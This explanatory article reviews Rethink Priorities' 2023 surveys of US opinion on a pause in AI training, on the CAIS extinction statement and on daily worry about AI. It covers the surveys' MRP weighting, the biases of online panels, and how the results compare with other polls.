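# Rethink Priorities' 2023 surveys of US opinion on AI risk and the pause letter

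## Why did Rethink Priorities run the surveys, and how were they done?

In April and June 2023, the American think tank Rethink Priorities ran two online surveys of US adults about artificial intelligence. The April survey dealt mainly with a proposal to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems. Jamie Elsey and David Moss, researchers at the think tank, reported it in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023). The June survey dealt mainly with a public statement about the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They reported it in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023), which lists Elsey as "Jamie E". Majorities supported the pause and the statement, though most people said they worried little about AI in daily life.

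The proposal to pause came from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found. On 22 March 2023, its pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest language model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. The signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general.

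By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, according to Kahn's (2023) Fortune report, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Kahn noted that the signatories had not defined a model's "power" or explained how anyone would verify a pause. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and saw no realistic way to carry it out without government enforcement. So the proposal that pollsters put to the public a few weeks later was contested among experts and vague in some practical details.

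On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, announced that leading scientists and executives had signed the one-sentence CAIS statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Bengio also signed this statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, like him a Turing Award winner, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no policy, so someone could agree with all of it and still think a six-month pause foolish. The Center was already using public opinion to support its case, and its press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future.

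### The organisation and its reasons

Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018. Its staff work on animal welfare, global health, AI and other causes, a mix common in effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and effort do the most good. Rethink Priorities has always been open about its close ties to the movement. It has described its aim as improving how the movement allocates its money and working hours, partly through commissioned research for aligned organisations. In a later appeal for donations, it listed among its achievements the EA Survey of the movement's members, more than 40 reports for the funders Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, and a team on AI governance that grew into a think tank.

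Rethink Priorities paid for the two surveys of the public itself, and nobody commissioned them. It takes no money from candidates or political parties, and both write-ups refer readers to its *Transparency* page, where it posts its tax filings. Self-funding meant that no client could push for a particular answer, but Rethink Priorities was not necessarily disinterested. Many people in effective altruism regard AI as a grave danger, and Elsey and Moss hoped that their estimates would inform "policy making and advocacy efforts". However, they also published results that would be awkward for a campaigner, especially the low level of daily worry about AI.

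YouGov had already asked Americans about a pause and about AI ending the human race, Monmouth University had asked about a federal agency for AI, and Harris, with the research organisation MITRE, had asked about regulation. Elsey and Moss set out to repeat and extend this work, using YouGov's poll as their main model. They called their survey a conceptual replication, meaning that they asked similar questions in somewhat different words to see whether they would get similar results. They had good reason to check, because most respondents had probably never considered a pause on AI research before a pollster brought it up, and people in that position may give a pseudo-opinion, an answer made up on the spot. Elsey and Moss raised this concern themselves, described their results as preliminary, and had a separate qualitative project under way on how people think about such questions.

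The April questionnaire covered the pause, regulation, worry about AI, the chance of extinction from AI within 10 and 50 years, the most likely causes of human extinction, whether AI would surpass human intelligence, and whether it would do more good or harm. In the narrower June questionnaire, Jamie E and Moss asked whether respondents agreed with the CAIS statement and, separately, whether they supported it. They also asked again about worry and the chance of extinction, this time by 2100. To keep order from biasing the results, they varied which of the two questions on the statement came first and randomised whether the answer options ran from positive to negative or the reverse. They asked three further questions about AI but kept the answers for private analysis.

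### Recruiting the respondents

Rethink Priorities ran both surveys in nearly the same way, using Prolific, a website where people sign up to answer researchers' questionnaires for money. Both samples were therefore opt-in, meaning that respondents had volunteered for a panel rather than being drawn at random from the population, as they would be in a probability sample.

The surveys recruited Prolific members who had registered as adults living in the United States. Elsey and Moss titled the invitation "A survey about current attitudes" and did not mention AI in it, so that it would not disproportionately attract people with a special interest in the subject. The April survey paid £0.75 for about five minutes and the June survey £0.60 for about four, both equivalent to £9 an hour. The questionnaire was in English only. It included two attention checks among the demographic questions, one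 near the start and one near the end, and Elsey and Moss excluded anyone who failed either from the analysis.

| | April survey | June survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 14 April 2023 | 2–3 June 2023 |
| Respondents recruited | 2,523 | 2,503 |
| Respondents analysed | 2,444 | 2,407 |
| Payment | £0.75 | £0.60 |

The surveys lost only 79 people in April and 96 in June, or between 3% and 4% of each sample. These include people who declined to take part after opening the survey, so even if some left when they learned it was about AI, they were too few to affect the results much.

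The version Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, dates the April survey to 14 April in the summary but 21 April in the methodology section. The PDF has 14 April in both places, which looks like a correction. By 14 April, the pause letter was about three weeks old. The June fieldwork began three days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, so many respondents may have first read it in the survey itself.

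Elsey and Moss set no quotas, so nothing in the recruitment kept the sample's mix of ages, incomes or party loyalties close to the country's. They used statistics to correct for the difference afterwards.

### From the sample to the population

Their method was multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP. It has two stages, and the second is the easier to follow, so take an invented example. Suppose that 60% of a sample are men, that 45% of the men support a pause, and that 57% of the women do. The unadjusted figure for support is

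0.60 × 45% + 0.40 × 57% = 49.8%.

But men make up only about 49% of the adult population. Give each sex its proper share and the figure becomes

0.49 × 45% + 0.51 × 57% = 51.1%.

This is poststratification, which multiplies the support in each group by that group's share of the population and adds up the results. The correction here is modest, 1.3 points, even though the sample was badly lopsided. Its size is the product of how far the sample's make-up is off (11 points) and how far apart the groups' answers are (12 points). If men and women answered alike, having too many men in the sample would not skew the result.

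Regression is useful because real surveys have to correct for many traits at once. Elsey and Moss used age, sex, race, education, household income, party identification, region and state, together with each state's Republican share of the 2020 presidential vote. They also let the effect of race differ between men and women, and the effect of education differ between age groups. These categories have far more possible combinations than there were respondents. A sample of 2,444 might contain only one black woman over 65 with a degree living in Oregon, or none, and one woman's answer would not reliably represent the opinion of everyone like her.

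A multilevel model gets round this by letting small groups borrow information from larger ones. In the simplest version, the estimate for a group is a compromise between the group's own average and the average of everybody:

estimate = w × (group average) + (1 − w) × (overall average), where w = n / (n + k).

Here n is the number of respondents in the group, and k is a number that the model estimates from the data, which is large when groups tend to be alike. The more respondents a group has, the more its own answers count. Suppose, again with invented figures, that k is 20 and overall support is 50%. If a state has four respondents, all in favour, then w = 4/24 and the model estimates the state's support at about 58% rather than 100%. If a state has 400 respondents, 60% of them in favour, then w = 400/420 and the estimate is 59.5%. The model that Elsey and Moss fitted follows the same principle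 but is more elaborate, because it uses patterns across age, education, party and other characteristics to predict what a group with few respondents would say.

Elsey and Moss then weighted the prediction for each combination of traits by its share of the adult population, which they took from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey. That survey does not record party identification, so they estimated it for each combination with a second model, built on the 2020 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey from Harvard. They repeated the procedure in June. This method, MRP, is widely used in political science and has produced good election forecasts from samples that were very unrepresentative of the electorate.

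The adjustment assumes that people who join Prolific think about AI the same way as other people of the same sex, age, education and party, and no amount of modelling can remove that assumption. In the invented example, weighting corrected for the number of men in the sample but couldn't change which men had answered. If those men think differently about AI from otherwise similar men, the adjusted figure will still be off.

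### The people an online panel misses

William McAuliffe raised this problem with YouGov's poll in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. YouGov also relies on volunteers, whom it recruits through advertising and partner websites. McAuliffe argued that such a panel cannot reach people without internet access and will include too few of those who are online but uncomfortable there. If comfort with the internet is correlated with views on AI, the results will be biased. He guessed that people who are more comfortable online worry more about AI risk because they understand the issue better, in which case the polls would overstate concern. He allowed that the bias could run the other way, since people who are afraid of computers tend not to use them.

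McAuliffe was thinking of Sturgis and Kuha's 2022 finding that YouGov's estimate of problem gambling in Britain was far higher than those of firms that sampled people at random. The presumed explanation is that online gambling is more addictive than offline gambling, so a panel of keen internet users includes too many people with a gambling problem.

McAuliffe had joined Rethink Priorities in 2021, and Elsey and Moss credit him with helping to develop the April survey. His objection applies to Prolific at least as strongly as to YouGov, because YouGov tries to invite a balanced set of panel members to each poll.

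Elsey and Moss tested for this problem using a question about how often respondents used the internet. They could not include the answers in MRP, so they used a more conventional weighting scheme to match infrequent users to their share of the population. The estimates hardly changed, and the same test on the June survey gave a similar result. For April, they also compared frequent and infrequent users with other traits held constant. Where the two groups differed, infrequent users tended to be *more* concerned about AI, the opposite of McAuliffe's guess. Elsey and Moss therefore thought their figures were unlikely to exaggerate public concern.

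I find the reply persuasive about people who are seldom online.

The results are less informative about people who are never online, since no online poll can question them. They made up around 7% of US adults in 2021, according to the Pew Research Center. If all of them opposed a pause, and the April estimates of 51% support and 25% opposition held for everyone else, national support would still be about 47%, against about 30% opposition.

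A larger group goes online every day but would not fill in questionnaires for 75 pence, and weighting by internet use does not correct for their absence. StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, argues that only a small fraction of people try to get into surveys for the money, and that wanting to do so is itself strange. It concedes that truly random samples are no longer available, so reweighting volunteers is a reasonable strategy, and one with a respectable record.

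AAPOR, the professional body for American pollsters, is stricter. In guidance quoted by the pollster Langer (2026), it advises researchers to avoid claims of "representativeness" for volunteer panels and calls a margin of sampling error for such a panel misleading. Elsey and Moss describe their adjusted estimates as representative of the US population. Their error margins come from the MRP model and show how uncertain the estimates are if the model is right. They do not account for the chance that Prolific's members are unusual in some way the model leaves out.

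Elsey and Moss concede that they cannot correct for every bias of this kind. Rethink Priorities goes further in the *Methodology* notes for its survey of effective altruists, where it calls such biases difficult or impossible to correct without a benchmark, such as a census or an election result. There has never been a vote on a six-month pause on training AI systems, so the surveys can't be checked against one.

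## What did the surveys find?

Elsey and Moss estimated that in April 2023, 51% of US adults supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know. Before answering, respondents read that some technology leaders wanted a pause and that others disagreed.

The 51% support for a pause was a bare majority. Elsey and Moss calculated a separate margin of error for each estimate, but as a rough guide, a simple random sample of 2,444 people has a margin of about 2 points either way on a figure near 50%, so true support could have been 49%. Net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, was 26 points, with a margin of about 3 points by the same rough calculation. Supporters clearly outnumbered opponents, by about two to one, but it is a little risky to say that most Americans supported a pause.

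Men opposed the pause about 1.5 times as often as women. With 25% opposed overall, that implies roughly 30% of men and 20% of women. The oldest respondents were the most supportive. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every group Elsey and Moss examined, and support did not differ noticeably by party.

Elsey and Moss also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. They estimated that 70% of adults would say yes and 21% no, with 9% unsure. Women were again more favourable than men, but this time party also mattered, with Democrats more favourable than Republicans or independents. Elsey and Moss suggest that some respondents may have pictured a pause that labs would impose on themselves without government involvement, or may have disliked the FDA model in particular. These are guesses,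 as they did not ask people for their reasons.

When asked about AI's overall effect, 48% of adults expected more good than harm, 31% expected more harm than good, 19% expected an even balance and 2% had no opinion. Since 70% wanted an FDA-style regulator, at least 18% of adults must have wanted one while expecting AI to do more good than harm. It is sensible to hold both views, just as people can want the FDA to vet medicines without thinking that medicines are bad for us.

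### Which attitudes went with support for a pause?

Elsey and Moss used regression to see which views about AI went together. They varied one attitude at a time, held the other AI attitudes at their median, and controlled for age, sex, race, region, education, income and party. People were more likely to support a pause if they expected more harm from AI, worried about it more, or thought extinction from AI within 50 years was more likely. Those who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. Optimists were also more likely to oppose regulation, but the links between views on regulation and both worry and the perceived likelihood of extinction were weaker and not robust.

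These associations come from a single survey, so they do not show which attitude came first. Someone might support a pause because they expect AI to cause harm, or might hear about the pause letter, like the idea, and conclude that AI must be harmful.

Worry also cannot account for all of the support. Elsey and Moss estimated that 72% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives, which leaves 28% who worried a fair amount or more. Even if all of the 28% had backed the pause, the other 23 points of the 51% support would have come from people who hardly worried about AI. That number would be higher if any of the worried adults were neutral or opposed.

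Elsey and Moss also estimated that 67% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. One in ten thought it already was, according to the breakdown in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls. Women were more sceptical than men that AI would surpass people, and older people were much more sceptical than younger ones. Yet women and the oldest respondents were keener on a pause, so a good deal of the support for one must have come from people with more ordinary objections to AI.

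### How likely did people think extinction was?

Elsey and Moss asked in April how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50 years. They estimated that 9% of adults thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years (the upper end of the margin of error was just above 10%) and 22% within 50 years. "Not at all likely" was the most common answer for both periods. Younger people were more likely than older people to think there was some chance of it.

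Rethink Priorities also asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. A reader tabulated the results in a comment on its Effective Altruism Forum post.

| Likeliest cause of human extinction | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 42% |
| Climate change | 27% |
| Asteroid impact | 9% |
| Pandemic | 8% |
| AI | 4% |

AI came last of the five threats, at 4%, behind asteroids. This is evidence against describing the American public of 2023 as gripped by fear of AI.

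However, Elsey pointed out in the same comment thread that respondents could choose only one cause, so AI might have ranked higher if they had rated each cause separately. If everyone had thought nuclear war the greatest danger and AI the second greatest, AI would have scored zero. The format can make a large difference for other causes. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where people could pick up to three, 26% picked a pandemic.

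Elsey also suspected that some people picked what they thought a good person on their political side should worry about. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to choose climate change, and Republicans were more likely to choose nuclear war. Among Republicans, 6% chose AI, compared with 3% of Democrats. This gap looks more like a side effect of fewer Republicans choosing climate change than a partisan split over AI.

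### Did people hide what they thought?

Elsey and Moss worried about social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Someone who believes AI might kill everyone within ten years might play down that fear to avoid seeming unhinged to a stranger, while others might exaggerate their fears to avoid seeming naive.

Rethink Priorities asked respondents what share of the US population thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely, to check whether many people privately held this belief but didn't admit it. People who are embarrassed by a belief may still report honestly how common they think it is.

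Respondents chose from ranges such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Those two ranges accounted for 64% of answers, and 0–10% was the most popular. Elsey and Moss fitted a smooth curve to the answers to turn the ranges into exact percentages. The median guess was 13% and the mean was 18%, both above the 9% who had expressed the belief themselves. At face value, this suggests that some people understated their own view.

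But people may be bad at guessing what others think, and Elsey and Moss concede that their data cannot separate the two explanations. If the true figure is 9%, a guess can be at most 9 points too low but up to 91 points too high, so careless or random answers will raise the mean even if nobody is hiding anything. A median guess of 40% would have been more worrying, but the median was only 4 points from the measured figure, which is weak evidence for either explanation.

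### The CAIS statement and the chance of extinction by 2100

In June, Jamie E and Moss estimated, majorities of US adults both agreed with the CAIS statement and supported it.

| | In favour | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 59% | 12% | 26% |
| Support or oppose | 58% | 18% | 22% |

These majorities are clearer than the one for a pause. The two questions produced nearly the same result, though a few people seem to have disagreed with the statement but been unwilling to say they opposed it. Most people in every age group were in support, and disagreement was highest among people aged 18 to 24.

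As Jamie E and Moss noted, people who agree with the statement may not support particular policies. Conversely, someone could find the comparison with nuclear war absurd and still want action on AI.

Rethink Priorities then asked respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was around 1%. An estimated 13% of US adults would answer exactly zero, with a margin of error from 11.1% to 14.6%.

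It may seem odd that one set of answers can have three such different "typical" values. Take ten invented respondents who answer

0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 45, 60, 88.

The most common answer, or mode, is 1, the only answer that appears twice. The median is 15, midway between the fifth and sixth answers, 10 and 20. The ten answers add up to 260, so the mean is 26. Only four people gave a higher figure than that.

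If the person who said 88 had said 28, the mean would drop to 20, while the median would stay at 15 and the mode at 1. A few very high answers can therefore raise the mean a lot. A headline that "Americans put the chance of extinction at 26%" would be correct about the mean but give a poor idea of what most of them said. Jamie E and Moss advise showing the full spread of answers instead.

They also doubted that everyone who typed in a percentage knew what it implied. A comparison with the April survey gives some support for this doubt. They later reported that 66% of adults in April had called extinction from AI "not at all likely", presumably within ten years. In June, only 13% gave it a probability of zero. The June question covered a longer period, which explains part of the gap, but people also seem to use "not at all likely" for chances they would put at 1% or 5% on a percentage scale.

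Jamie E and Moss compared the public's answers with those of specialists and found them "not obviously very out of step". The median in a survey of AI researchers was about 5–10%. Well-known individuals' estimates ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and 3% for the philosopher Will MacAskill to over 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran campaigner on AI risk. This range is so wide that the public's answers were unlikely to fall outside it.

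### Why did some people reject the statement?

A quarter of the public disagreed with the CAIS statement. Moss and Sleegers (2023) investigated the reasons in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. They put the statement to 1,101 new US respondents on Prolific and asked them to explain their answers in their own words. They then sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into themes. An explanation could fall under several themes or none.

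| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

Many people in the largest group objected to the statement's comparison of AI with risks such as nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Others named climate change, which the statement does not mention. Some who denied that AI would cause extinction still wanted it carefully monitored, or feared what governments would do with it. So not all of the 26% who disagreed in June were dismissing the dangers of AI, and advocates might win some of them over by dropping the comparison with nuclear war. That is only a hypothesis, and Moss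 and Sleegers proposed experiments to test it.

Respondents who thought that AI was not a threat *yet* tended to think this settled the question. One said they could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably. Another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Few explained why a danger some years off would need no preparation now. They may have assumed that there would be time to prepare later, but their answers were too short to tell.

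Among people who disagreed with the CAIS statement, younger people were much more likely than older ones to say that other priorities mattered more (43.3% versus 27.8%). Older people were somewhat more likely to deny that AI would cause extinction (28.4% versus 19.1%). This may help explain why, in the two main surveys, younger people were the most likely both to think AI could cause extinction and to reject the statement. Perhaps they took the danger seriously but considered climate change more serious. However, Moss and Sleegers had not predicted the age difference and thought it needed confirmation from larger studies.

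The shares in the table are rough. Moss and Sleegers did not weight this sample to match the population, and half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger. People also don't always know their real reasons, and may come up with a respectable one when asked.

The table above is more reliable to quote than the press release, Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), which gives the share who thought AI was not yet a threat as 7.9%. The correct figure is 21.6%. The 7.9% figure is the share who mentioned this theme along with other priorities.

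### Daily worry since 2023

Elsey and Moss asked how much people worried, in their daily lives, about the negative effects AI could have on them or on society. They asked about daily worry because a person can call extinction from AI very concerning and then not think about it for a month. Rethink Priorities repeated the question in June 2023 and again in *Pulse*, its larger survey about charitable giving and good causes, which had 4,890 respondents in 2024. The second wave of *Pulse*, with about 5,600 respondents, followed in 2025.

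| How much people worried | April 2023 | June 2023 | July–Sept 2024 | Feb–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% | 27% | 29% |
| A lot, or nearly all the time | 8% | 8% | 14% | 15% |

The share who worried little or not at all (the first two rows combined) was 72% in April 2023 (the rounded figures add to 71%), 68% in June 2023, 60% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. It fell by about 16 points over two years but remained a majority.

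*US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) measures the change across all the answers with the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random American from 2025 worries more than a random American from April 2023, with ties counted as half. Going by the table, the person from 2025 worries more in about 44% of such pairs, the person from 2023 worries more in 27%, and 29% are ties. That gives about 59%, which matches the published figure, whereas no change would give 50%. The rise in worry was real but modest, and nearly all of it had happened by the summer of 2024. Between the two Pulse surveys, the figure was just 51%, with a margin from 50% to 52%.

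Some of the rise between 2023 and 2024 could come from a change of method. All the surveys used MRP to adjust their results, but only the 2024 survey used quotas to balance its sample. In a comment under Jamie E and Moss's *Pulse 2024* (2024), Moss acknowledged that the surveys did not investigate why people had become more worried. He recalled that people who agreed with the CAIS statement had mentioned warnings from technology experts, the *Terminator* films and how fast AI seemed to learn.

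These levels of worry are also hard to judge because the 2023 surveys had no questions about how much people worried about anything else. Many of the 42% who thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of extinction may have worried about it only a little from day to day. The series can support the narrower claim that most people who endorsed strong statements about AI's dangers were not living in dread of it. In June 2023, 59% agreed with the CAIS statement and 68% worried little or not at all, so at least 27% of adults did both.

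In 2025, Americans still tended to agree that AI is dangerous and leaned slightly against speeding up its development, but more than half worried little or not at all. On a scale from −3 to +3, their average agreement with a statement that AI poses significant danger was 1.2, and their average support for speeding up AI development was −0.3.

Jamie E and Moss thought worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI, and planned to check with a third wave of Pulse later in 2025. Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published results from it. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports answers to a different question, which are consistent with a plateau. In both 2023 and June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI.

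## Did the wording of the questions produce the support?

On 3 April 2023, eleven days before Elsey and Moss ran their survey, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked respondents whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". It found 69% in support (41% strongly), 13% opposed and 18% unsure.

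Peter Wildeford, the Rethink Priorities co-founder who later reviewed Elsey and Moss's draft, thought highly of YouGov but objected to this question. YouGov had told people that a thousand leaders wanted a pause, without mentioning anyone who opposed one. Wildeford expected this to push respondents towards saying yes, and wanted pollsters to state both sides.

### YouGov's test of its own question

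YouGov responded to criticism of this kind by running a split-ballot experiment, in which a pollster randomly gives respondents different wordings of one question. Between 7 and 11 April, YouGov put three versions to 1,000 adult citizens. When the question gave no context, 57% supported the pause and 22% opposed it. With the original wording, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it. The third version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits", and 60% supported the pause while 20% opposed it. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least for the versions it had tried.

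This is slightly stronger than the data allow. With about 333 people per wording and support near 60%, the margin of error on the difference between two wordings is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 333) ≈ 7.4 points,

and weighting makes it a little larger. Mentioning the letter raised support by 4 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 11. To detect a 5-point effect reliably, YouGov would have needed some 1,500 people per wording. Still, 57% backed a pause without reading about the thousand leaders, so the leaders cannot account for most of the support.

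Before the pause question, YouGov had asked everyone, including the "no context" group, how likely AI was to end the human race. Thinking about that may well make someone more inclined to support a pause. The 57% may therefore be higher than the pause question would have produced on its own, and the earlier questions may have obscured differences between the three wordings.

Support also fell between YouGov's two polls, from 69% on 3 April to 61% about a week later, even though the wording was the same. The 8-point drop is larger than any difference between wordings in the experiment, and probably too large to be due to chance. Nobody knows why support fell, but in the second poll YouGov changed the order of the questions and surveyed citizens rather than all adults, and the letter was no longer fresh news. If the questions about extinction had any effect, they probably would have raised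 support.

### Rethink Priorities' version

Elsey and Moss adapted YouGov's question to reduce demand effects, shifts in answers caused by cues about what the questioner seems to expect. They told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and briefly gave the opposing view of "other technology leaders". This was more even-handed than YouGov's attempt at balance, which cited a thousand leaders on one side and unnamed critics on the other.

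The table compares net support in these polls and two later ones from AI Impacts' list. YouGov ran the July poll with the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution on AI, and surveyed only voters.

| Poll (2023) | What respondents considered | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Pause, with signatories' case | 69% | 13% | +56 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Pause, no context | 57% | 22% | +35 |
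| YouGov, 7–11 April | Pause, with signatories' case | 61% | 19% | +42 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Pause, with both sides' case | 60% | 20% | +40 |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April | Pause, with both sides' case | 51% | 25% | +26 |
| YouGov, June | Six-month pause | 56% | 20% | +36 |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Legally enforced pause | 49% | 25% | +24 |

Elsey and Moss concluded that more people supported a pause than opposed it under moderately different framings, as the table shows. They also suggested that their more neutral wording might explain why they found less support (51%) than YouGov (57–61%). It might, but they gave every respondent the same wording, and the two organizations' surveys also used different panels, dates and answer options, so comparing these figures can't isolate the effect of wording.

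Elsey and Moss offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, while YouGov's respondents could only support, oppose or say they were unsure. Among those who took a side, support was 51/76, or 67%, in the Rethink Priorities survey and 60/80, or 75%, in YouGov's version with critics. Leaving out everyone else therefore narrows the gap only from 9 points to 8. The neutral option could still explain the gap if most of the people who chose it would otherwise have said "somewhat support", but we can't tell from either survey whether they would. Elsey and Moss could have isolated the effect of wording by giving a random half of their own sample YouGov's question.

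### What were people agreeing to?

The pause letter was about systems more powerful than GPT-4, whereas the pollsters asked about a pause on some kinds of AI research or development. Respondents could have been picturing whichever kind they liked least, such as military robots, deepfakes or chatbots that do homework, so their support for a pause is weaker evidence of support for the letter than it looks.

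Making the pause compulsory does not seem to have greatly reduced support. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research, 49% supported it. This is close to Elsey and Moss's figure, though it comes from a different sample three months later.

A ban on AI research drew less support than a pause. Between 8 and 19 March, just before the letter came out, Public First (2023), a British polling firm, asked 2,052 US adults to rate "Banning new research into AI" from 1 (a very bad idea) to 7 (a very good one). Only 24% gave it 5 or more, while 48% gave it 3 or less. This suggests that people were not simply approving anything that sounded cautious. It does not contradict the support for a six-month pause, which is a different policy.

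Public First also asked people whether AI development should speed up, slow down or continue at about the same pace; 33% chose slowing down, 11% speeding up and 39% the current pace. In July, the AI Policy Institute found 72% for slowing down and 12% for moving more quickly, apparently without offering the current pace as an answer. Opinion may have moved over those four months, but the missing option probably explains much of the jump from 33% to 72%. When a poll reports that most Americans want AI slowed down, it is therefore useful to know whether they could have chosen the current pace.

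### Where the polls disagreed most

On some other questions, Rethink Priorities' results were much further from those of earlier pollsters.

| Question | Earlier poll | Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Should a federal agency regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs? | 55% in favour (Monmouth) | 70% yes |
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 9% more good (Monmouth) | 48% more good |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | Median 1%, next 100 years (Public First) | Median 15%, by 2100 |
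| Should AI research stop? | 24% call a ban a good idea (Public First) | 51% support a pause |

The gap on regulation is hard to explain by wording, because the two questions were nearly the same. Monmouth University (2023) asked whether people favoured a federal agency regulating AI the way the FDA approves drugs. Elsey and Moss asked whether AI "should be regulated by a federal agency" and put the comparison with the FDA in brackets. Perhaps some of Elsey and Moss's respondents wanted some kind of rules and did not think much about the agency. In November 2022, Harris and MITRE asked about government regulation in general, and 82% were in favour.

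Timing could also matter, since Monmouth interviewed people in January, before GPT-4 or the pause letter. The sample could matter too. Monmouth telephoned 805 randomly selected adults, with a margin of error of 5.7 points, while the other pollsters in the table relied on online surveys. If the difference comes from who answered, Prolific's members may be keener on regulation than the public, even after weighting. One poll from a different month isn't enough to establish this, but it is a reason not to treat 70% as exact.

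Wording is a much better explanation for the gap on whether AI would do more good or harm. Monmouth's question began "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence", a phrase that made more sense in 1987, when Cambridge Reports asked Americans the same question. Monmouth had also just told respondents that people sometimes describe AI as computers "being able to think for themselves". Elsey and Moss suspected that this description made people think of frightening machines.

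Monmouth's answer options probably contributed too. Monmouth let respondents choose only more good, more harm or about equal amounts, and 46% chose "equal". Elsey and Moss offered more gradations, so people who expected slightly more good than harm could say so, and only 19% chose the middle. But the options cannot explain the whole difference, because even if all 27 points lost from the middle had gone to "more good", Monmouth's 9% would have risen only to 36%, below Elsey and Moss's 48%. *What does the public think about AI*, a polling review by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, also found that surveys differed on whether people felt more positive or negative about AI.

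The pollsters collected answers about the chance of extinction in very different ways. Public First offered six fixed options, three of which were 1% or lower.

| Risk of extinction from AI in the next 100 years | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% |
| 1 in 2 | 7% |
| Over 1 in 2 | 7% |
| Don't know | 28% |

Among the people who gave Public First a figure, the median answer was 1 in 100. Public First's list of options included 1 in 10,000, and seeing that option makes it seem a sensible answer. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage instead, and few people asked for a percentage will think of 0.01. The different time periods cannot explain the gap, because Public First asked about a longer period, which should have produced a higher figure. Rethink Priorities expected such answers to depend heavily on the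 question and the options.

Even with Public First's list, 26% of all respondents put the risk at 1 in 10 or more. The firm's write-up, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023), gives the figure as 19% in the summary and 26% later on, but the tables support 26%.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argues that people's true estimate, if they have one, must be much lower than 15%, because they consider several other threats more serious. This would follow if people's probability estimates were consistent with each other, which is doubtful.

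Pollsters can also get quite different answers to the same sentence. In June, 59% of Rethink Priorities' respondents agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. Two or three days later, YouGov got 55% and 18%. The AI Policy Institute got 70% and 11% in July. Since the wording was the same, the 15-point spread in agreement must come from differences in the sample, the date, the answer options or the preceding questions.

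### What does "concerned" mean?

In its poll of 3 April, YouGov (2023) also asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It found 19% very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned, 17% not concerned at all and 13% unsure. The 46% who were very or somewhat concerned about this possibility did not necessarily expect it to happen.

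According to Elsey and Moss, people answering the question might be reporting how probable they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt about it. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million can reasonably answer "very concerned", because extinction would be very bad. Answering "not at all concerned" could also sound callous.

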